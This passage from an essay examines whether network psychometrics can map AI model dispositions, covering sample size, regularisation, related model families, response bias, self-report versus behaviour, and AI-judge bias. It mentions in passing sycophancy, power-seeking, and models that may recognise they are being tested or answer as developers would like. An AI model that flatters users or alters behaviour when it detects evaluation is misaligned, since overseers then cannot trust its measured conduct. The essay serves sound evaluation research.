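If r is 0.2, the factor is about 0.8 with 100 respondents, which is inconclusive, and about 176 with 400. If r is exactly zero, the factor is 1/5 with 24 respondents, 1/10 with 100 and 1/20 with 400. Evidence for a real association therefore grows quickly with sample size, while evidence that there is none grows only with the square root of N. Even when the correlation is exactly zero, it takes about 100 respondents to get strong evidence that two traits are unrelated, so 24 AI models could not provide strong evidence that any edge is absent.

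Huth and colleagues conclude that readers should be cautious about individual edges, not that the published networks are wrong. *Bayesian Analysis of the Ordinal Markov Random Field* reports a reanalysis of data on post-traumatic stress. The data left great uncertainty about which complete network was right but supported some parts of it well. This agrees with the replication studies, in which the strongest edges usually reappeared.

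Larger samples gave firmer results. In an earlier version of their paper, which covered 294 networks, Huth and colleagues reported that networks with more than 70 respondents per possible edge had enough evidence to settle more than half of their edges. The study in which Forbes and colleagues tested the same people twice had only 3.4 respondents per possible edge. Petrova and Burden tested 37 behaviours. A network of 37 dispositions would have 37 × 36 / 2 = 666 possible edges, so it would need more than 46,000 AI models to reach 70 per edge. That ratio comes from psychological data with edges of the usual strength, and stronger edges would need fewer respondents.

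### What regularisation assumes

Psychologists adopted regularisation largely because they had too few respondents for the number of edges. The penalty makes a network easier to estimate, but does so by assuming that most edges are zero, which statisticians call the bet on sparsity.

Epskamp, Kruis and Marsman (2017), in *Estimating psychopathological networks*, simulated answers from a network in which every node connects to every other node with the same weight. This violates regularisation's assumption that most possible edges are absent. Unless the sample was large, the regularised network left out many of the edges and gave the rest different strengths. A reader would have concluded that some symptoms were directly linked and others weren't, although the symptoms were interchangeable. When the simulated network had only a fifth of the possible edges, regularisation recovered it very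 well.

A simplified calculation shows how the false pattern arises. In the earlier example of ten traits that all correlate equally, every partial correlation was 0.10. With 200 respondents, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.07, so most estimates fall between −0.04 and 0.24. If the penalty removes every edge estimated below 0.10, about half of the 45 edges disappear at random. In a second sample, about half disappear at random again, so only about half of the first network's edges reappear, even though all 45 exist and none has changed.

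A network of AI dispositions may well be of this kind, given the broad factor that Petrova and Burden found. Software that uses regularisation would draw it with separate clusters, gaps and a few apparently important bridges that would look like discoveries.

Leaving out the penalty can produce false edges. In another simulation, Epskamp and colleagues generated 19 symptoms from two correlated hidden traits, chronic low mood and anxiety, with a few exceptions, including four symptoms that appeared under both disorders and should therefore form bridging edges. With 1,000 respondents, the regularised network showed the two groups but had far too few edges and found only two of the four bridges. The unregularised network contained many strong edges that do not exist. A third method, which assumes that a few hidden traits explain everything, produced two dense groups and missed the exceptions.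 In smaller samples, then, each method's results partly reflected its own assumptions. With 5,000 respondents, the regularised and unregularised networks looked much the same.

Williams, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2019), in *On Nonregularized Estimation of Psychological Networks*, recommend methods without a penalty for most psychological data. They note that the standard penalized procedure came from fields such as genomics, where datasets often have more variables than observations. Psychologists usually have many more people than nodes, so they can predict each node from all the others by ordinary regression and keep only the edges that the data support, or bootstrap the partial correlations and keep those whose intervals exclude zero. In simulations, these methods produced fewer false edges than the standard procedure and worked about equally well for sparse and dense networks.

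With a significance test, researchers can also choose the rate of false edges. At the usual 5% level, a network with 666 possible edges and no real ones would show about 33 edges by chance. A stricter level would remove most of these false edges, but it would also remove some real edges in any network that has them.

This advice depends on having many respondents per node. *Why Overfitting Is Not (Usually) a Problem in Partial Correlation Networks* argues that unpenalised estimates become seriously unstable only when the ratio of nodes to respondents is so high that psychologists rarely encounter it. A network of 37 dispositions estimated from 24 AI models has more nodes than respondents.

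### The standard error of an edge

The precision of a single edge is easy to estimate. On Fisher's z scale, a transformation that gives weak and strong correlations nearly the same sampling error, the standard error of a partial correlation is about

1 / √(N − k − 3),

where N is the number of independent respondents and k the number of variables held constant. For correlations below about 0.3, the z value and the correlation are almost equal.

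In a network of 37 dispositions, each edge links two dispositions while holding the other 35 constant. With 24 AI models, N − k − 3 is −14 and the formula gives no result, because an unregularised network can't be estimated from a table with fewer rows (models) than columns (dispositions). Regularised software would still produce a network, but it would depend heavily on the assumption that the true network is sparse.

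*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) has one of the largest tables of safety scores, covering 192 AI models. With 192 rows and 37 dispositions, the standard error of an edge would be 1/√154, or about 0.08. An edge would have to reach about 0.16 to differ significantly from zero in a single test, and about 0.31 after a standard correction for 666 tests. Only 134 of the AI models had a valid score on every item that the researchers kept, and using only those would raise the standard error to 0.10.

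A study of 37 dispositions would need about 820 independent AI models to have an 80% chance of detecting an edge of 0.1 in a single test. If every pair of dispositions correlated at 0.5, the edges would be about 0.03, and the study would need roughly 10,000 models.

### AI models have relatives

These figures assume that the rows are independent, but rows of AI models are not. Developers release the same AI model in several sizes, and in both base and conversational versions, which other people then adapt or merge. AI models from different companies learn from much of the same internet text. A developer may also train a new AI model on an older one's answers, which is known as distillation. This can make AI models from rival companies closely related, and the connection would not be visible in the table of scores.

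Anthropologists met this problem in 1889, when Francis Galton pointed out that societies with a shared history aren't separate cases, because one may have inherited or borrowed a custom from another. According to *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022), biologists and linguists later recognised the same problem with related species and languages, and all three fields first tried to select unrelated cases.

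Several studies have found that related AI models resemble each other, though none of them measured dispositions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two AI models give the same answer when both are wrong. Across 349 AI models on one leaderboard, this agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for pairs from the same company and about 8 points higher for pairs with the same architecture. On another benchmark, two related Llama models, one of which also processes images, agreed 97% of the time. Accurate AI models agreed more than weak ones, so the best AI models from rival companies may be less independent than their separate origins suggest.

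*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared internal signals that show where AI models attend in a text. Agreement averaged 0.97 between a base version and its conversational version, 0.89 between different sizes from one family, and 0.76 between AI models from different laboratories with different training data. Even the last figure is high, perhaps because any competent reader would attend to many of the same words.

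The most useful figures come from Hardy and colleagues' analysis of a leaderboard of more than 4,000 AI models. Differences between benchmarks, mainly in difficulty, accounted for 43.1% of the variance in scores on six capability benchmarks. The contributor, meaning the recorded source of an entry, accounted for 8.6%, architecture for 4.2%, and the type of further training for 1.9%. Combinations of these accounted for most of the rest, leaving 15.0% unexplained. The contributor share partly reflects unrecorded differences in training data, computing power and documentation, so it does not measure the skill of particular people.

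These variance shares imply how strongly the scores of related entries should correlate. On any single benchmark the 43.1% drops out, leaving about 57 points of variance. Two entries with the same contributor, architecture and type of training share about 42 of those points, so their scores should correlate at about 0.74. The correlation should be about 0.22 for entries that share only a contributor and about 0.12 for those that share only an architecture. The 0.74 estimate is rough because it relies on combinations that are rare in the data, and Hardy and colleagues advise against reading much into any one of those variance shares.

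Suppose the 192 AI models came in 24 families of eight, and that scores within a family correlated at 0.5. The usual formula for effective sample size divides the number of models by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the family size and ρ is the correlation within families. Here the divisor is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, so the 192 models would provide roughly as much information as 43 independent ones.

The formula is exact only for means, such as the average sycophancy of all AI models. For a correlation between two traits, the simplest version of the correction replaces ρ with the product of the two traits' correlations within families. Here that product is 0.25, which lowers the divisor to 2.75 and raises the effective number to about 70. But if the link between two traits comes only from differences between families, such as developers' different training methods, there are 24 independent cases, however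 many versions each developer releases.

Related AI models can also create an edge. If one developer happens to train its AI model against both flattery and risky advice, eight versions of that model will score low on both, and a single decision will look like eight confirmations of a link between the two traits. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 AI models on multiple-choice questions and found that a few models had a large effect on the results. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After he corrected for guessing, the little that remained could be traced to two pairs of near-duplicates and that same model.

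Hardy and colleagues also re-ranked the leaderboard by general ability after adjusting for contributors and other sources of variation. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.86, but only one AI model from the original top 1% stayed there.

### Thirty answers from one AI model

An evaluator who cannot find more AI models can easily get more answers from each, which makes the scores more accurate. Suppose that 24 AI models differ in sycophancy with a standard deviation of 1, and that a single test run adds random noise with the same standard deviation. Half of the variance in single-run scores is then noise. If power-seeking scores are equally noisy and the two traits truly correlate at 0.5, single runs will show a correlation of only 0.25 on average. Averaging thirty runs per AI model raises this to 0.48. Psychologists can rarely do the same, because people get tired and remember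 their earlier answers.

The number of respondents is still 24, so the standard error of a plain correlation is 0.22 even with perfect scores. If the evaluator entered all 720 runs as separate rows, the software would report a standard error of about 0.04. It would also produce an unregularised network of all 37 dispositions without warning, because 720 rows are enough for the calculation. That network would mix differences between AI models with random variation between runs of the same model.

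The variation between runs may not contain much structure anyway. In the same study, Ali detected no pattern in independently drawn answers from a single AI model. A pattern appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or worked examples in the prompt, so the test procedure produced it.

*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that one AI model's results on a programming benchmark can vary by up to 30 percentage points depending on the scaffold, the software that runs it as an agent. Rows for the same model with different scaffolds are therefore more than repeated measurements, but they still belong to one family because they share that model.

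### Scores also need respondents

Each node in a map of dispositions would probably be a score from many items, and calculating that score can itself require many AI models. Evaluators increasingly use item response theory, which gives each item a difficulty and a discrimination (how sharply the chance of a given answer changes with the trait). The software estimates both from the respondents' answers, and AI benchmarks have few respondents.

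Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well the estimation works under these conditions. They generated artificial response matrices from realistic item properties and ability distributions taken from six benchmarks, so they knew the true values. They compared four estimation tools under 18,000 simulated conditions. The classical tools could be impossible to run on large benchmarks. The faster tools ran but gave unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few AI models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Abilities are likely to be non-normal in practice because scores tend to cluster by model family.

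*Model or Scaffold?* reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 respondents too few to recover the properties of items well. They recommend simulating data from one's own fitted model and checking whether the software recovers the values used in the simulation. Even the table of 192 AI models was small for this purpose. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split it in half, and the 25 items of one benchmark that seemed most discriminating in the first half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second. Mild regularisation, which made extreme values less likely, raised this to 68%. It assumed that few items are extraordinarily informative, which is easier to defend than assuming that most dispositions are unrelated.

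### What the existing AI models could support

The simplest way to estimate edges more precisely is to put fewer dispositions in the network. The table gives the approximate standard error of an edge for several network sizes. The columns for 43 and 70 independent AI models correspond to the two estimates for 192 AI models in families of eight.

| Dispositions | Possible edges | 24 AI models | 43 | 70 | 192 |
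|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 37 | 666 | none | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

A study of eight dispositions with the equivalent of 70 independent AI models could detect edges of about 0.25 or more, and those edges would be worth estimating well. With 24 AI models, it could detect only edges of about 0.5 or more, even with so few dispositions.

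Psychologists can plan a larger study. *A general Monte Carlo method for sample size analysis* (2026) offers an automated search for the number of respondents a network needs. An AI evaluator could run the same search, but the network might need more unrelated AI models than exist.

If the 24 AI models are the only ones of interest, the table covers the whole population, and a plain correlation describes them correctly apart from measurement error. But in a network of 37 dispositions, the partial correlations have no unique value even for those 24. Most evaluators also want to know about AI models that nobody has tested yet, so sampling error still matters to them.

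Reducing 37 behaviours to eight nodes means adding several behaviours together under one name, such as dishonesty. The total is useful only if those behaviours reflect the same disposition.

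## Do the nodes measure what their names say?

An edge joins two columns of scores that the researcher has named. If a column called "sycophancy" mostly reflects how long an AI model's answers are, an edge between it and power-seeking is mislabelled, because it actually joins length and power-seeking. Adding respondents would make the estimate of that edge more precise without correcting the label. Psychologists have mild forms of this problem with people, but with AI models it can be so severe that the score reflects little of the intended trait.

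### Noisy questions create edges as well as hiding them

Many psychological networks use one question per node. Someone's answer to a question about how well they slept depends both on their sleep and on how they interpret the word "well". Fried explains in *Measurement error in network models* that questionnaires usually ask several questions about the same thing so that the quirks of each question average out. Kankaanpää, de Ron and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Multiple-Indicator Approaches to Account for Measurement Error in Dynamic Networks* that most networks of change over time still use a single question per node.

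A score's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the thing measured, and the rest is random error. Low reliability weakens a plain correlation, as in the earlier example of single test runs. With partial correlations, it can also produce a false edge, because controlling for a badly measured variable removes only part of its influence.

Take the example of coffee, cancer and smoking again, with invented numbers. Coffee drinking (X) and cancer risk (Y) each correlate at 0.7 with smoking (Z), and at 0.49 with each other. With one variable held constant, the partial correlation is

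(r_XY − r_XZ × r_YZ) / √((1 − r_XZ²)(1 − r_YZ²)).

Since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, the numerator is zero. Smoking accounts for the whole association between coffee and cancer, so there should be no edge between them.

Suppose the survey measures smoking with one vague question whose reliability is 0.5. Smoking's measured correlations with coffee and cancer fall to 0.7 × √0.5, or about 0.495, and their product falls to 0.245. The partial correlation between coffee and cancer becomes (0.49 − 0.245) / (1 − 0.245), or about 0.32. That is a strong edge by the standards of psychological networks, and measurement error produces all of it. Even a good measure of smoking, with a reliability of 0.8, would leave an edge of 0.16.

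If all three variables had a reliability of 0.5, the false edge would be 0.14, and the true edge between coffee and smoking would shrink from 0.57 to 0.29. So noise makes true and false edges closer in size.

De Ron and colleagues simulated a chain of symptoms in which each node has edges only to its neighbours, with 250 to 5,000 respondents. Without measurement error, using one question per node recovered the chain almost perfectly, even with 250 people. With error, small samples missed many of the true edges. Large samples found most of them but also produced more false edges. This is expected from the calculation above, because the estimate converges to 0.32 as the sample grows.

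Researchers disagree about whether large samples solve the problem. Fried describes recovery as quite good from about 500 to 1,000 people, even when error is severe. *The effects of omitted variables and measurement error* reports simulations in which sample size made no difference to the harm. The disagreement may arise because more data helps to detect weakened edges but doesn't remove false ones.

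Asking more questions is more efficient. In de Ron's simulations with 500 respondents, averaging three questions per symptom worked about as well as more elaborate methods. Above 1,000 respondents, a method that estimates the hidden symptoms and their network together produced fewer false edges. Evaluators can easily average many questions per AI model, but this removes only errors that differ between questions.

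### Two nodes for one disposition

Two nodes in a network can also measure the same thing. Suppose two test scenarios for sycophancy are so similar that their scores correlate at 0.9, and each correlates at 0.5 with power-seeking. If the network includes only one of the scenarios, its edge to power-seeking is 0.5. If it includes both, the edge between them is 0.87, and each one's edge to power-seeking is only 0.13. The strongest edge would then join two wordings of one test, and the link between sycophancy and power-seeking would look negligible.

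The redundancy also raises centrality. Each scenario now has a strength of 1.0, twice what it would have had alone. *Measuring the influence of beliefs in belief networks* (2021) points out that redundant nodes inflate almost every measure of a node's influence.

Unique Variable Analysis is a procedure for finding such duplicates. As *An Experimental Study of Dimension Reduction Methods on Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes it, the software estimates a network and calculates how similar each pair of nodes is in its connections. It then reduces the redundant groups and repeats the process until no pair scores 0.25 or more. The score is the weighted topological overlap. In its usual form, for nodes i and j, it is

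(a_ij + Σ a_iu × a_uj) / (min(k_i, k_j) + 1 − a_ij),

where a is the absolute weight of an edge, k is a node's strength, and the sum runs over all other nodes u. The top line adds the direct edge to the paths through shared neighbours, and the bottom line adjusts for how connected the nodes are overall. In the example, the two sycophancy scenarios have an overlap of 0.78, far above the cutoff. Each has an overlap of 0.22 with power-seeking, which is just below it.

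When two nodes are redundant, *UVA* in the software package EGAnet keeps the one whose largest overlap with any other node is lower, according to its documentation. The belief-network study used judgement as well, keeping survey items that related to a broader political concept and whose answers varied more.

These rules can flag distinct nodes as redundant when the nodes or respondents are few, so someone has to read the items before deleting any. Three traits that all correlate at 0.5 have an overlap of 0.33 in a network of their own, so the cutoff would flag them as redundant although any two share only a quarter of their variance. *Emotional Regulation, Coping, and Resilience in Informal Caregivers* uses another rule, which treats two nodes as redundant if more than 75% of their correlations with the other nodes are statistically equal. With 24 AI models, correlations of 0.2 and 0.5 would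 usually count as equal, so this rule could discard dispositions that are quite different.

### Answering the scale instead of the question

AI models tend to agree with questionnaire items regardless of content, so their answers to all the questions share an error. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that AI models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. On a five-point scale, the gap between their scores on positively and negatively worded items ranged from 0.6 points for GPT-4 to 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The average gap for people was near zero.

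Researchers still give AI models human questionnaires. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) profiles 22 AI models on 56 traits from 11 questionnaires. Whether such profiles reflect personality at all depends on how much of the variation between AI models is response bias, a preference for one end of the scale whatever the question.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* measures that share using items worded in opposite directions. "I worry about things" is a forward item for neuroticism, and "I keep my cool" is a reverse item. If respondents differ mainly in neuroticism, those who agree more with the forward items agree less with the reverse ones, so average scores on the two sets correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in their tendency to choose high or low numbers, the averages correlate positively. For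 neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among 56 AI models.

If trait and bias are independent, and forward and reverse items measure the trait equally well, the share of variation due to bias is (1 + r) / 2. That gives 9% for people and 84% for AI models. Across the five traits, the share ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for AI models.

Five of the 56 AI models gave the same number in answer to all 300 questions, but the correlations were still between 0.55 and 0.74 without them, so a few broken models do not explain the result. Eagerness to agree alone does not explain it either, because some models favoured low numbers. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the 46 open ones but more biased than the average person. Ten models are too few to say much about the best current systems.

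Such a bias can produce very strong edges. Suppose two questionnaires measure unrelated traits, both contain only forward items, and the same bias accounts for 85% of the variation in each. Their scores will correlate at 0.85. If the second questionnaire has only reverse items, and the researcher flips the scores as usual, the correlation becomes −0.85, so the sign of the edge would depend on how the questions were worded. For human respondents, with a bias share of 12%, the correlation would be only 0.12. These figures are upper limits, since the study found that an AI model's bias was less consistent between questionnaires and gambling tasks than within one questionnaire.

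Averaging equal numbers of forward and reverse items cancels the bias, but the researchers found that little else remained in the scores. They compared 29 scales and tasks with different proportions of reverse items. AI models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average when almost none were reversed, and at about zero when the scale was balanced. Across the 29, the correlation between the proportion of reverse items and this internal consistency was −0.95 (−0.41 for people). A node built from a balanced questionnaire would therefore be nearly free of bias but consist mostly of noise.

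The result also poses a problem for the view of measurement in *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026), which treats a construct as a set of connected variables with no hidden cause, and reliability as the strength of their connections. By this standard, a bias that affects every answer would make a questionnaire more reliable.

Yes-or-no answers, the data for an Ising model, can also be biased. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some AI models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no", including current reasoning models. It suggests that calibration can often remove this bias, for example by measuring which answer an AI model leans towards when the question has no content.

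### What is left of the Big Five

Items written for people may also make little sense for AI models. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) assessed five Big Five inventories and found that the original human items did not adequately cover the traits as they would apply to AI models, but adapted items could. They gave the best inventory to 244 AI models from 49 families. Differences between AI models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92.

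The 3% would do no harm if the other 97% came from differences between items that affect all AI models alike. If the 97% were random noise, a score averaged over 30 answers would have a reliability of about 0.48, as poor as that of the vague smoking question. The merging of the traits is a worse problem for a network, because nodes such as agreeableness and conscientiousness would contain nearly the same data. Zierahn and colleagues also compared base AI models with versions trained to follow instructions, and found that this training moved scores towards socially desirable traits. That shift may be part of what the merged traits have in common.

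The main component that Plisiecki and colleagues found across 45 questionnaires is also related to desirability. Three psychology students rated what agreeing with each of 289 items would imply about a respondent. AI models that scored high on the component tended not to endorse socially desirable statements, and an item's desirability predicted its link to the component better than its references to inner experience did. Together, the six properties the students rated explained only 22.1% of the variation in how closely items followed the component, so most of its meaning remains unknown.

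The component's share of the variance, 47.1%, may also be higher than conventional scoring would give. Plisiecki and colleagues weighted the items of each questionnaire to capture the main pattern in the AI models' own answers, rather than adding up answers by the published scoring keys. This weighting favours any tendency that runs through all the questionnaires. But a researcher who used the published keys would still have to show that such a tendency did not produce the edges.

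*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports distinct profiles of personality, moral views and thinking style for different AI models across several languages. This is compatible with the studies that find little in the questionnaires, because small differences become statistically clear when each AI model answers many times, and a stable preference for certain numbers would also give each model a recognisable profile.

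*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) offers an older defence, arguing that the five factors need not reappear as long as scores are reliable and relate to behaviour as they should. That is fair, and it makes behaviour the deciding test. However, scores in that study varied because AI models played many assigned characters, while a map of AI dispositions needs scores that distinguish one AI model from another.

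### Questions written for AI models

Perhaps AI models could describe themselves accurately if the questions were about things they do rather than about human traits. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 items about behaviour such as flattering users, refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 AI models 30 times. About half of the 240 items with an agreement scale were reverse-keyed.

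Contreras found five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. They reappeared when he split the runs in half, and when he averaged each AI model's runs so that only 25 rows remained. When he left out each developer's AI models in turn, at least 90% of the items stayed with their original factor. This is a very good result by the standards of the replication dispute in psychology.

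He then compared the self-descriptions with behaviour. Each of the 25 AI models answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times, for a total of 2,500 answers. A panel of three AI judges rated every answer, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table gives the correlations across the AI models.

| Disposition | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
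|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The AI models' self-reports correlated with human ratings at 0.09 on average (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, because people and AI judges agreed well about which models were cautious. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it among the most guarded. Self-reports did better on verbosity, but models that called themselves wordy tended only slightly to write more words (a correlation of 0.12).

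With 25 AI models, the intervals for single dispositions are wide. The interval for guardedness runs from −0.49 to 0.16, so a weak positive relation is still possible. Noise in the human ratings also weakens every correlation with them, but correcting for it left four of the five correlations between −0.18 and 0.26.

A network of these five self-report scores might well replicate, but it would still map how AI models describe themselves. Even those descriptions might depend on the question format. Contreras also wrote four-option scenario questions intended to measure the same behaviours, and the AI models' ranking on these questions was unrelated to their ranking on the agreement scale (an average correlation of −0.07).

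Other studies also found that good internal statistics do not guarantee a relation to behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), 11 AI models answered a Big Five questionnaire in assigned roles. Their answers were as internally consistent as those in human samples, but their scores correlated with behaviour at only about 0.06 to 0.07. Jung et al. (2026) found in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* that scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality sometimes correlated negatively with behaviour in related tasks.

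### Recognising the question

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, suggest why the questionnaires look so orderly. They took 104 real requests, each with five possible answers. Earlier research had used ratings by 681 people to link these answers to values or personality traits. They calculated how probable each answer was for eight open AI models, used these probabilities to rank the values and traits each model favoured, and compared the ranking with the model's questionnaire scores.

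Two questionnaires about the same values produced similar rankings of those values, with an average correlation of 0.74, and two about personality correlated at 0.77. The correlations between questionnaires and answer probabilities were only 0.11 to 0.31. The value or trait an item targeted explained about half of the variation in an AI model's questionnaire answers, but explained no more of the variation in the probabilities than expected by chance.

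The wording of the items may account for the difference. A question about having a forgiving nature obviously concerns agreeableness. The AI models could usually tell what a questionnaire item measured, but they almost never could for the realistic answers. Song and colleagues then rewrote 84 items to be less obvious, such as by changing "is talkative" to a description of someone who keeps talking after others have run out of things to say. The share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24% for the personality items and from 53% to 43% for the values items, though the second drop could be due to chance.

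Role-play showed the same contrast. When the researchers told AI models to answer as an older or a right-wing person, the models' questionnaire answers shifted roughly the way real groups' answers differ. The probabilities of the realistic answers also shifted, but in directions unrelated to the differences between the human groups.

Song's study has two limits as evidence about networks. First, it compares the order of traits within each AI model, whereas a network uses differences between AI models. Second, if answers linked to the same trait have unrelated probabilities, the probabilities may be a poor measure of traits. The researchers partly address the second limit by showing that human ratings of the same answers contain a little structure for values.

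AI models' training data may also contain the questionnaires, which researchers call contamination. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 AI models on four well-known inventories. The models matched items to the right trait with an average score of 0.94 out of 1 (guessing would give 0.2 for the Big Five). When asked to answer in a way that would reach a target score, GPT-5 missed by 0.10 points on average, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

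These figures are better evidence of understanding than of memory, since a reader who had never seen the inventory could also link "forgiving" to agreeableness. When the AI models were given the inventory's name and an item's number and asked to reproduce the item, their answers had an average similarity of 0.31 to the real text, compared with 0.32 for a general description of the trait. But GPT-5 reached 0.56 and correctly guessed a missing key word in 79% of items, so some recent AI models probably have memorised part of the material.

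How an AI model learned what each item measures matters less for a network than how that knowledge affects its answers. The model can answer consistently without having the trait, and it can give the answers its developers would like. Han and colleagues showed that AI models can do this when told to, but not that they do it unprompted. Behavioural tests have a similar problem, because an AI model may recognise that it is being tested, and later models may train on scenarios that evaluators have published.

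### Measuring what AI models do

The obvious response is to score behaviour instead of relying on self-report. Contreras's results support this, because people and AI judges agreed about behaviour at 0.51 on average, far better than either agreed with the self-descriptions. Petrova and Burden's scenarios, in which an AI model has to act under pressure, are therefore a better basis for a network than a personality questionnaire.

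Response bias can remain even when a test scores behaviour. The comparison of 29 scales and tasks included gambles in which the AI model picks option A or B, and these were at least as biased as the questionnaires. If the riskier gamble is always B, an AI model that prefers the letter B looks risk-seeking. Open-ended conversations have no lettered options, so a preference for one letter should not affect them.

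Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, developed a formal way to measure behavioural tendencies, which they call propensities. They studied risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of answering beyond what one knows. For each tendency, they wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice tasks, so that failures would reflect the tendency more than a lack of ability. They told 12 AI models to adopt each tendency at seven different strengths.

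The estimated propensity usually followed the instruction closely, with correlations above 0.9 for most combinations of AI model and tendency. This is useful evidence that the scores measure the tendencies they are named after, because the researchers changed each tendency themselves and the score moved with it. Such a test is easier to pass when the instruction and the task both concern the same thing, such as a preference for red. Some combinations also failed, including one AI model whose measured introversion barely responded to the instruction (a correlation of 0.12).

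Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report that propensities help to predict behaviour on tasks that were not used to estimate them. They trained a program to predict whether an AI model would succeed at a task from ratings of the abilities the task required, then added ratings of the propensities it called for. They measured accuracy as the chance that the program ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. On benchmarks left out of training, the propensity ratings raised accuracy by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of 12 AI models. On new items from benchmarks included in training, the gain was 0.0015, which could be due to chance.

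That gain is small, and it supports a network only indirectly, because the added information described the tasks and a network needs scores that describe the AI models. The result shows that success depends partly on which propensities a task calls for, but it does not show that an AI model's estimated risk aversion predicts its behaviour elsewhere.

### Too much and too little

The framework raises a further difficulty for networks, because too much or too little caution can cause failure, whereas more ability never makes a task harder. In one of the study's examples, an AI model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value. A very cautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one would try for the $500, so both would fail.

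Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task an "ideal band" of propensity, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The chance that an AI model with propensity θ succeeds is

A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, a sets how sharp the limits are, and A scales the peak to 1. The first curve penalises too little of the propensity and the second too much. The product is a hill with its top in the middle of the band. If the upper limit is infinitely high, the formula turns into the ordinary item response curve for an ability.

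*Network psychometrics in practice* notes that edges in the usual networks represent straight-line relations. Such edges can miss a relation that rises and then falls. Five hypothetical AI models might have caution levels of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and scores for useful advice of 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0. Caution determines usefulness completely here, but the correlation is exactly zero, so a Gaussian graphical model of the two would have no edge. The correlation would be −0.96 if an evaluator tested only the three AI models from 0 upwards, and +0.96 with only the three from 0 downwards, so two research groups could publish edges with opposite signs without either making a statistical error.

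The hill also affects what a node measures. Many benchmarks report the share of tasks an AI model passes. If an AI model can fail by being either reckless or timid, two AI models with opposite tendencies can get the same score, and "caution" is the wrong name for that score. To measure caution, evaluators would have to record the direction of each failure or estimate θ itself. Even with θ as the node, its relation to other dispositions could be curved.

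### One judge for every node

Scoring open-ended behaviour requires a judge, now usually another AI model. If the same judge scores every disposition, its biases affect all the scores. Suppose a judge gives higher scores to long, well-organised answers, and this bias accounts for a fifth of the variance in the scores for each disposition. Two otherwise unrelated dispositions will then correlate at 0.2, because the AI models that write such answers score higher on both.

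The effect of this on a network depends on how the other nodes are scored. If the judge scored all eight dispositions in a network, each pair would have a false edge of about 0.09, and together these edges would look like a weak general factor, much as they would if general capability influenced every score. If the judge scored only two of the eight, and the researcher counted the others automatically, the false edge would stay at 0.2 and join only those two, which would be much easier to mistake for a discovery.

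Contreras's data clearly show how a judge's taste can affect ratings. The AI judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. People seem to have judged whether the extra words were unnecessary, whereas the AI judges rated little more than length.

His result for responsiveness suggests a less visible bias. AI models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's. If all three measures reflected one shared quality, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should have been at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. Judges and AI models may share an idea of what makes a good assistant that differs somewhat from people's. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings. The evidence is only suggestive, because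 it comes from 25 AI models and the shortfall from 0.31 could be chance.

Contreras used three AI judges from different companies, and none of them rated its own company's models. This guards against favouritism and the quirks of a single judge, but averaging the ratings would not remove a preference that all three judges share. High agreement between the judges does not rule out such a preference, because sharing it would also make them agree.

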